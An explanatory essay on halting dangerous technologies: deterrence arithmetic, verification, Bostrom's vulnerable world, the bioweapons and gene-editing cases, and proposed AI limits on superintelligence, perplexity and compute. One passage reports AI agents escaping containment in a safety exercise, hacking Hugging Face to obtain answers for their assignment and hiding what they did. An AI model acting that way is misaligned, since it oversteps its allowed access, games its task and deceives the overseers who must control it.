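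Much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Hughes describes a trade dispute over European restrictions on genetically modified crops, in which the World Trade Organization required Europe to show that the crops were unsafe. A halt normally puts the burden on developers instead, who must show that they can proceed safely. If the standard is complete certainty, they will never meet it, since no experiment can show that an accident is impossible. A more practical standard would set a maximum acceptable risk and name the tests in advance, so that neither side could change the requirements after seeing the results. Jones suggests another reason to end a delay, which is that further waiting may at some point no longer make the technology safer. Society then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

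Bostrom worries that a short halt could turn into permanent relinquishment without anyone choosing it. He compares the decision-makers to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Even if each decision-maker is consistent, the same can happen when the people in charge are usually healthy and not very old, because waiting a few more decades will suit them and then their successors. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but that a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion might postpone the decision forever.

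How long a halt lasts therefore depends partly on its form. A leading company that pauses alone will have to decide again when its rivals catch up, while a government moratorium can last longer. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it results from a mass movement that makes the technology disreputable than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He considers a tightly enforced worldwide ban the most likely to become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere.

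In January 2012 leading bird flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made the virus spread more easily, but the pause lasted a year. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments that might make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the halt three years later, when new review rules were ready.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986 and to reconsider the ban by 1990. Its scientists worked out a method for setting safe catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994. But the members could not agree on how to supervise the hunt, and many had come to oppose whaling altogether. The ban is still in force. Japan, one of the countries that most wanted to resume, left the commission in 2019 to do so. Whaling is an old industry, so the comparison with new technology is loose, but in this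 case the scientific problem was easier to solve than the political one.

A halt can also do harm by ending too suddenly. Bostrom points out that chips and algorithms might go on improving during a pause in AI development. When the pause ended, developers could use all the improvements at once, and AI might advance faster than if nobody had paused. A halt that covers only part of a field therefore needs a plan for resuming in stages, with time to test each stage.

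A halt can reasonably be permanent, as with the ban on biological weapons. If a halt has an exit condition, the parties can settle in advance what happens if they disagree about whether it has been met. One stubborn government may be able to end the halt too soon if it lapses unless renewed, or keep it forever if it continues until the parties vote to lift it. A lapse is the better default when mistakes would be limited and the expected benefits are large, as with most medical research. Continuation is better when a single mistake could be irreversible and the benefits can wait.

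## Why parties would break a halt and what could hold them to it

Even if everyone agrees on when a halt should end, one party may resume work early. Japan left the International Whaling Commission openly, but a government or company that wants a lead over its rivals has good reason to resume in secret.

### The reward for carrying on alone

Suppose two rival countries agree to stop developing a dangerous technology, which makes both safer than they would be in a race. If one resumes while the other keeps its word, the one that resumes gets the profits or military advantage to itself, and the other faces the danger without those gains. If both resume, at least neither falls behind. Each country therefore does better by resuming, whatever the other does, and they may end up racing even though both would have preferred a mutual halt. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

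Kurzweil warned of "economic suicide" for a country left behind. Joy thought an arms race might be the greatest risk, because "once such a race begins, it's very hard to end it". He also noted that the people developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were competing largely for money, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientists had a wartime enemy. Companies, which far outnumber governments, may therefore want to break a halt too.

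A government may break a halt out of fear as well as ambition. Even if it does not want a lead, it may resume work because it suspects, perhaps wrongly, that its rival already has. Inspections help with both problems because they deter cheating and reassure governments that are complying.

### When compliance pays

A simple inequality shows what it takes to remove the temptation. Let *p* be the chance that others detect a breach, *L* what the cheat loses if they do, and *G* what the cheat gains if they don't. (These letters have different meanings here from those in the earlier rule about catastrophe.) A party that weighs only its own gains and losses will comply if

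*p* × *L* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *G*

The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. Rearranging shows that the lowest chance of detection that will deter the party is *G*/(*G* + *L*). The table uses invented figures, with a gain of 10 throughout.

| Gain from cheating, *G* | Penalty if caught, *L* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
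| 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |

A heavy penalty can make up for poor inspection. To deter cheating, inspectors need to catch only one cheat in five if cheats stand to lose four times what they would gain, but two in three if they stand to lose only half what they would gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development and finds that a 32% chance of detection would be enough in one worked example.

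A penalty deters only those who expect to suffer it, so governments cannot just announce a larger *L*. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and military action may start a war. If half of the cheats who are caught go unpunished and keep their gains, the chance of detection needed in the top row doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite years of sanctions. Inspectors found discrepancies in its nuclear accounts in 1992, it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

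Inspectors must also detect a breach while the cheat is still vulnerable to punishment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the nuclear standoff with a race to build artificial general intelligence. A country that launches a nuclear attack must expect retaliation, so the more destructive the weapons are, the less attractive it is to strike first. The paper assumes that the winner of the AI race would completely dominate everyone else. In that case nobody could punish the winner, and *L* would fall to zero once the race was over. The assumption is extreme, but even a smaller advantage could make punishment harder.

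Another approach is to reduce *G*. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an AI agreement by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. If the terms make it hard to build a large lead, a defector has less to gain. Governments can also offer members something they would lose by leaving. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, promises members help with civilian nuclear power.

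Fairly mild penalties were enough to enforce the ban on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers had substitutes to sell, so most had little reason to cheat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and destroyed illegal stocks, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect the breach without entering a factory because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, but breaches involving most other technologies would be harder to detect.

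### Why more parties make it harder

A halt that every party will probably keep may still fail, because one breach can be enough. Suppose ten parties could each break a halt, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all ten keep to it for twenty years is

(1 − 0.01)^(10 × 20) = 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

If each of ten parties independently had a 1% chance of breaking the halt each year, the halt would have about a 13% chance of lasting twenty years, although each party would have an 82% chance of complying throughout. With only two parties, the halt would have a 67% chance of lasting that long. For ten parties to have a 90% chance of reaching twenty years, the yearly risk from each would have to fall to about one in 1,900.

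The calculation assumes that the parties act independently, but the same war or recession might tempt several of them to break the halt at once. If breaches cluster and the risk from each party stays the same, more years will pass without a breach, and the halt will be more likely to last. The calculation also assumes that one breach ends the halt, which is true of a technology like a self-copying organism that nobody could recall. In other cases, the remaining parties might punish the offender and maintain the halt.

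A halt has to restrain only the parties able to do the forbidden work. That may mean a few governments if the work needs a scarce input, but it means many thousands of people if any trained biologist could do it. Joy expected the new technologies to fall into the second group.

### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Forbidden work is much harder to detect when it resembles legitimate work. Joy wrote that the difficulty of verification is "directly proportional" to the difficulty of telling the two apart. He thought the atomic scientists of 1945 had faced a simpler problem, because commercial and military uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate and instruments could measure radioactivity. He expected those uses to be harder to separate in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Enforcing the relinquishment of these technologies would, in his view, take something like the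 verification needed for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", and it would have to cover computer networks as well as laboratories.

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) have since developed a similar idea in *Dual Use Deception*, which separates two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If those uses are hard to tell apart, governments need either better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. If the technology is also highly integrated, those inspections reach into many ordinary businesses. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and that the building around it may contain valuable trade secrets unrelated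 to weapons.

Joy's principle covers only part of the problem, because inspectors must notice an activity before they can classify it. A very small underground nuclear test is unmistakable once someone examines the site, but it may never attract attention. Inspectors can easily find a large factory from the air but may still not know what it makes.

He expected companies to resist the loss of privacy and proposed new legal protection for the commercial secrets that inspectors would see. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report forbidden work "even at high personal cost". Insiders can explain what equipment is for, which satellite images cannot show, so a country may improve verification more by protecting whistleblowers than by buying better sensors.

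### Driving the work underground

Kurzweil's objection to broad bans can be laid out in four steps:

1. A ban stops the people who obey laws.
2. Some people who don't obey laws will continue in secret.
3. Regulators and other scientists can no longer see or influence their work.
4. The least responsible people therefore end up with a monopoly on deadly expertise, and nobody else knows how to defend against it.

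The conclusion also assumes that people working in secret can get nearly as far without an open field to draw on. Secret groups normally learn from published papers, hire people trained at universities and buy equipment designed for legitimate laboratories. Much of that supply stops if the open work does. They also cannot recruit openly or ask outside experts to find their mistakes.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had money, property and members with scientific training. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one meant for animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Its attempts to use botulinum toxin also failed. The sect did make the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A private group working in secret can therefore be deadly and still fall far short of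 what a state can do. However, this evidence is thirty years old, and biological work has since become cheaper and easier.

Kurzweil named terrorists as his example, but his argument applies better to governments, which can work in secret more effectively because they can build closed cities and pay thousands of scientists. The argument has less force against a ban on one design.

Max More of the Extropy Institute compared one-sided relinquishment to unilateral disarmament. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they could defend themselves against less scrupulous developers. This works if the resulting knowledge gives defenders a lasting advantage. If attack remains easier than defence, faster development gives everyone better weapons, including the less scrupulous developers.

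He also argued that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. The world has done better than his argument suggests. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom counts nine nuclear states and no known private owner of a bomb, and partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation. Nine is still too many, but dozens of other countries could have built a bomb and did not.

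### Whether regulation would be easier to enforce

Hughes concluded from the history of arms control that complete prohibition of dual-use technologies "has never been politically feasible", because people want their benefits. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept anytime, anywhere inspections of nuclear facilities under the arms reduction treaties of the early 1990s. Both also refused to let international agencies freely investigate laboratories that could do defensive biological work. The only progress he saw was slight and came from bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitor peaceful uses and try to discourage weapons.

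His claim holds for whole technologies, since no treaty has abolished nuclear physics or microbiology. But governments have agreed to ban particular uses of both. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans a class of weapons but lets the chemical industry continue. Its inspectors visit commercial plants, and by 2023 member states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, so the treaty did not remove the enforcement problem, but it shows that countries can accept a ban, with inspections, inside a very large dual-use industry.

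Whether a ban blocks defensive research, as he objects, also depends on how it is written. The Biological Weapons Convention lets countries work with dangerous microbes for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This allows vaccine research, but it also gives a country that is cheating an excuse for having the microbes. Defensive work carries its own risk. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, although a National Academies panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove it.

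Instead of bans, Hughes proposed international agencies with the power to inspect and enforce. Besides controls on DNA machines, he suggested automatic monitoring for danger, including satellites that could detect the heat of runaway nanomachines and a wider version of the networks that already track epidemics and computer viruses. The agencies would also check scientific publications for signs of worrying research and set standards for laboratory records, materials and staff. Public money, partly from a tax on the companies that profit, would pay for safer designs and defences. He thought this would be easier in open societies, where unions, journalists and campaign groups can notice problems that official inspectors miss.

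Regulation has some advantages over a ban. Companies that can keep selling useful products have less reason to cheat, and they may report competitors who break the rules. A licensing agency also learns who works in the field and where. But the forbidden work is just as hard to find as it would be under a ban. If the rules allow laboratories to make most viruses and forbid them to make a few, an inspector still has to tell which virus is in the freezer. Forbidden work may even be easier to hide under regulation, because more work is allowed.

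Hughes himself wrote that any monitoring system can be deceived, that dangerous biology can take place in very small rooms, and that the idea of a "facility" makes no sense at all for AI. The last point is less true now, because training the most advanced AI systems takes enormous data centres. He also described how the United Nations had failed to compel Iraq, Iran, North Korea or Sudan to cooperate. His agencies would need the same governments to open their laboratories and punish offenders, so most of the problem he raised against Joy's plan also applies to his own.

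### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Deterrence also assumes that everyone has something to lose. Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction, including people who did not care what happened to them afterwards. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

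Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to explain why, and each explanation would have spread the secret. Governments could have closed physics departments or confiscated glass, but students would have kept working out the answer. He thinks it was good luck that real bombs are difficult to build.

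Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something very illegal, no global authority can reliably solve the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

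| Kind of vulnerability | What goes wrong | Main remedy Bostrom considers |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Intensive policing within every country |
| "Safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Strong global governance |
| "Worse global warming" | Many people profit from small harms that add up to disaster | Global governance that makes every state regulate |
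| "Surprising strangelets" | An experiment has a hidden danger that nobody foresaw | More caution, which may not be enough |

Relinquishment is only a limited part of his answer. He argues that stopping all technology would itself be a catastrophe, but that it makes sense to give up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material cheaper to produce. Better morals would not solve the problem either, since a single destructive person might be enough. He estimates that halving the number of destructive people might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%.

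He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. No value of *L* would deter them, so the police would have to stop every one in advance. To show what this might take, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would watch the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

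Surveillance inside one country would not protect its neighbours from a country that refused to adopt it, and it would not stop governments from attacking each other. Bostrom therefore adds global governance strong enough to make states comply. He doubts that the world could wait for a warning before building such a system, because building it would take years and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond.

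### The fear of tyranny

More said that adding coercion to relinquishment would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia", and the freedom tag is roughly what he had in mind. A government could use the tag's cameras to find dissidents, and a regime that could see every conspiracy would be very hard to remove. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance might help despots and enforce conformity, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He says almost nothing about how likely these outcomes are, because he set out to describe one reason for such powers and left the overall judgement to others.

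Some critics think the remedy is worse than the danger. Lerner (2018) argues in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* that a global sovereign with modern technology and a mission to save humanity would be a greater threat than a world of separate states. Voters can hold a national government to account more easily than a distant global body, and separate countries can try different policies, so one mistake does not ruin everyone. Borders objects in *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* that states have killed far more people than individuals or companies have, and that nobody regulates the regulators. He blames Covid-19 on research that governments approved and funded. The pandemic's origin is still disputed, so this example proves little, but the anthrax letters of 2001 support his general point that official permission does not make dangerous work safe.

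Bostrom replies that people could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government might switch the system on for its own ends. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system, and showing each official only the information needed for the case. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that basic science should stay open forever. He wants to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions, and hopes for what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". Nobody has yet shown that a system on this scale would resist a government determined to abuse it.

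The danger of tyranny varies greatly with what a halt forbids. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear plants for more than half a century without monitoring people's homes, because it can count uranium at a limited number of sites. The case for watching everybody applies only if individuals can do the damage with ordinary materials. A halt imposed while the work still needs rare skills or large equipment can be enforced with much lighter policing. Campaigners who worry about surveillance therefore have a reason to prefer earlier stopping points, even though these give up more useful research.

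### Biological weapons

Joy called the American decision to abandon biological weapons a "shining example of relinquishment". In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up these weapons and limit its biological research to defence, without asking the Soviet Union to do the same first. Early the next year he extended the decision to toxins, and the army then destroyed its stocks.

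The American military lost little that it valued by giving up biological weapons, because they acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also saw that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Joy stressed this last reason, writing that such weapons took enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily, so the country was safer without them. In terms of the deterrence condition, *G* was close to zero or even negative, so the United States would have complied without inspections.

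The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but does not require routine inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Both *p* and *L* were therefore low for any government that still wanted the weapons.

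The Soviet government was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, but it expanded its programme soon after signing. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which used its civilian pharmaceutical work as cover for weapons research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior official who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's openness had not reassured them, and the treaty gave them no way to check.

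In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some Western scientists found the meat story plausible for years. The evidence became much stronger in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. It had lasted almost twenty years, and insiders did more to expose it than any instrument did, much as Joy would have expected.

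Inspectors on the ground can also struggle, as they did in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors with unusually wide powers visited a plant called Al Hakam, which Iraq said made animal feed. They became suspicious, but Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had produced biological weapons there. Inspectors had the buildings destroyed the following year.

Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting a protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, saying it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. (The United States abandoned only the protocol talks; Hughes is mistaken in writing that it withdrew from the convention itself.) War on the Rocks also mentions disputes over export controls, and argues that the technology made these political quarrels harder to settle. The convention still has no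 standing verification system. American officials continue to say that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both countries deny.

Hughes concludes from the Soviet programme that relinquishment cannot work and that countries need strong defences. The programme does show that a promise without inspections will not stop a government that wants to cheat, but not that the American decision was a mistake. The United States kept its vaccines and its nuclear weapons, and did not return to biological weapons when it learned that the Soviet Union had cheated. Joy's example is good evidence that a country can give up a weapon it considers more trouble than it is worth, but much weaker evidence that governments and companies would give up technologies they badly want.

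### Heritable human gene editing

By 2018 scientists and governments had been discouraging inherited changes to human genes for decades. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty of 1997, forbids them, and many countries have their own laws. In 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to start a pregnancy until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. China had had guidelines against this since 2003, but they set no clear criminal penalty.

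He Jiankui, then at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to enter cells. Doctors already had safe ways to prevent infection during fertility treatment, so editing exposed the children to risks for very little benefit. The edits did not exactly reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and they may not have reached every cell. Another woman in the trial later gave birth to a third edited child.

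He always meant to reveal what he had done, because a secret experiment could not have made him famous. Detection was therefore nearly certain eventually, but he seems to have expected admiration rather than prison. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents. China has since made implanting edited human embryos a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. *L* is therefore much larger and clearer for the next Chinese scientist who considers such an experiment than it was for He.

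Several American scientists knew about his plans, and at least one knew of the pregnancy months before the births. Some told him they disapproved, but none alerted the public. Joy's code of conduct would have required more of them, but they had no agreed place to report him, and some may have felt bound by confidentiality.

The norm survived this breach. Other scientists condemned He Jiankui almost at once. A single edited birth does not spread by itself, so the other parties had time to respond and tighten the rules. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he has not announced a pregnancy. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly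 allowed them.

Companies are now testing the norm. In 2025 at least three American companies were working towards edited embryos. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, said it wanted to prevent inherited disease. Bootstrap Bio was also interested in enhancing healthy children. Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and said it would first study whether editing could be safe. By the start of 2026 none had announced a pregnancy.

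American law blocks clinical trials indirectly. Since the end of 2015, Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's annual funding law to stop the agency from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The rule lapses if Congress doesn't renew it. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. They can't enforce one, but their members would make useful allies for regulators, since a disaster with edited babies could damage the whole industry.

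A company that cannot edit human embryos in the United States may look for a country that will let it. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered the United Arab Emirates, and Bootstrap Bio had discussed working in Honduras. This is the problem of many parties again, since one willing government could give every company a place to work. Editing also looks much like the ordinary work of a fertility clinic, which handles embryos every day and has good reasons to keep patients' records private. An inspector would probably have to test the embryos or the children to be sure whether they had been edited.

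## Where a stopping point for AI would be set

There is no agreed test for superintelligence, whereas a laboratory can test an embryo for edits. Some people who want to stop short of superintelligence would ban it directly. Others would limit a measured ability or the amount of computing used to train a model.

### Forbidding the system

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, is the best-known attempt to ban a type of AI system. The institute described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it.

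The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, how many dissenters would block a consensus, or which country's public would have to approve. A petition can leave these questions open so that people with different plans can all sign it, but a law would have to settle them. The statement's threshold for superintelligence is also very high. A company could argue that its system fell below it because some people were still better at a few tasks, even if the system was already too capable for anyone to control.

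Lawmakers in two countries have since tried to write such a ban. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill in the US Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from earlier that month, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

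The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first part of this definition before they introduced the bill. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it now covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier wording might have banned products already on sale, because the AI models of 2026 arguably match ordinary people at a broad range of tasks, including translation, programming and exam questions. The newer wording still leaves open whether a system must beat the average adult or the best specialist, and who would draw up the list of tasks.

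Under the bill, a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence would settle such questions, with advice from a board of experts. Companies would submit their plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it to the public. The bill would also ban systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

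Testers can look for these abilities in systems that are far from superintelligent, so the department would not have to wait for a superintelligent one. But if deceiving people is enough to qualify, the ban would cover systems that exist today. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done.

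Besides the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. These conditions are administrative, so officials could meet them within a year or two even if nobody had learned how to control a more powerful system. Anyone who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison.

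Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Two other American bills set the stopping point differently. In March 2026 Sanders proposed a halt on building data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The bill went to the commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). Harmless AI needs data centres as much as dangerous AI does, so the halt would restrict both. A Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, relies on testing. Its definition of superintelligence, as summarised by the legislative site CongressDocket, includes "long-term autonomous operation"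 and "superhuman cognitive performance". The bill counts a system as advanced above 10^26 operations, ten times the level in Sanders's September bill, although the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition for Congress to approve. Neither bill had become law when Sanders and Casar introduced theirs.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", meaning the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. Sobel also supported an amendment, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch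 Amendment*, that similarly refers to systems that can "escape human oversight".

This definition comes closer to what people fear. It would exclude a brilliant system that stayed under control but might include a narrower one that could disable the police. Nobody can safely let a system try to defeat the army to see whether it could, so the draft relies on earlier signs. A minister would have to list four "precursor skills": breaking into computers, manipulating people into causing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology.

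Developers would commit a crime if they deliberately or recklessly worked towards superintelligence. If a company trained a model that was much better at hacking than its predecessor, for example, a court would presume that the company had created a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still need to show that the company had ignored the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. The minister would decide which signs of risk count, and a criminal court would decide each case with help from expert evidence. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could have to pay £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

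Sobel's bill has little chance of passing. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the British government will not support this one, though it is considering narrower measures against national security risks.

### Limiting a measured ability

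These definitions all leave a great deal to the judgement of officials or courts. A numerical limit would leave them less to argue about. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies share a set of limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

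A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each piece of text that might come next. To score it, testers look up the probability *p* that it gave to the piece that really did come next. They do this for all *N* pieces of a long sample and calculate

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0, so lower scores are better.

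A small drop in a model's loss, also called log-perplexity, can accompany a very large gain in what the model can do. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports that OpenAI's figure for loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki wrote that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8, and one model reached about 0.76. If the figures use natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the model typically gives the correct text a probability only about 26% higher.

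Pachocki argued that perplexity had remained a reliable guide to ability while other tests went out of date within months. Under his plan, each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted companies to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to have safeguards in place before each step up. This would be a series of moratoria, each ending once the companies met its condition.

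Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy for companies to game, and would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

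His first objection is that loss measures only the result of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards to solve science problems, write code and behave as its developers want. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in ability. A company that had reached the limit could put all its effort into reinforcement learning, and its models would keep improving while their official loss stayed the same.

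Companies could also game a limit more easily than they can game ordinary tests. They usually want high scores, which take either real ability or access to the answers. Under a limit they would want low scores, which are easy to get on purpose. For example, a company could exclude the kinds of text that the testers used from pretraining, so that its model predicted that text poorly but remained strong at everything else. Using an agreed, secret sample of text would make this harder, but somebody outside the companies would have to run the test on unreleased models.

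Loss also has no obvious stopping point. A limit of 0.75 is no more natural than one of 0.74, and a company that needed a slightly lower loss for its next product would have a strong reason to ask for 0.74. Much would depend on the safety milestones and on who decided whether a company had met them. In September Casar rejected voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

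### Limiting computation

Before they start a training run, developers know roughly how much computation it will take, so a limit on computation can stop a model before it is trained. Such a limit covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, while a limit on loss would miss reinforcement learning, as Kaplan pointed out.

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, which they hoped the United States and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which officials would monitor. Anyone could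 carry out smaller runs freely.

Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a language model by multiplying together six, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of pieces of text in its training data. A model with 70 billion parameters that learned from 2.4 trillion pieces of text would take almost exactly 10^24 FLOP. A single H100, a chip that many AI companies use, can do about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so it would take more than 60 years to reach the upper threshold and less than eight months to reach the lower one.

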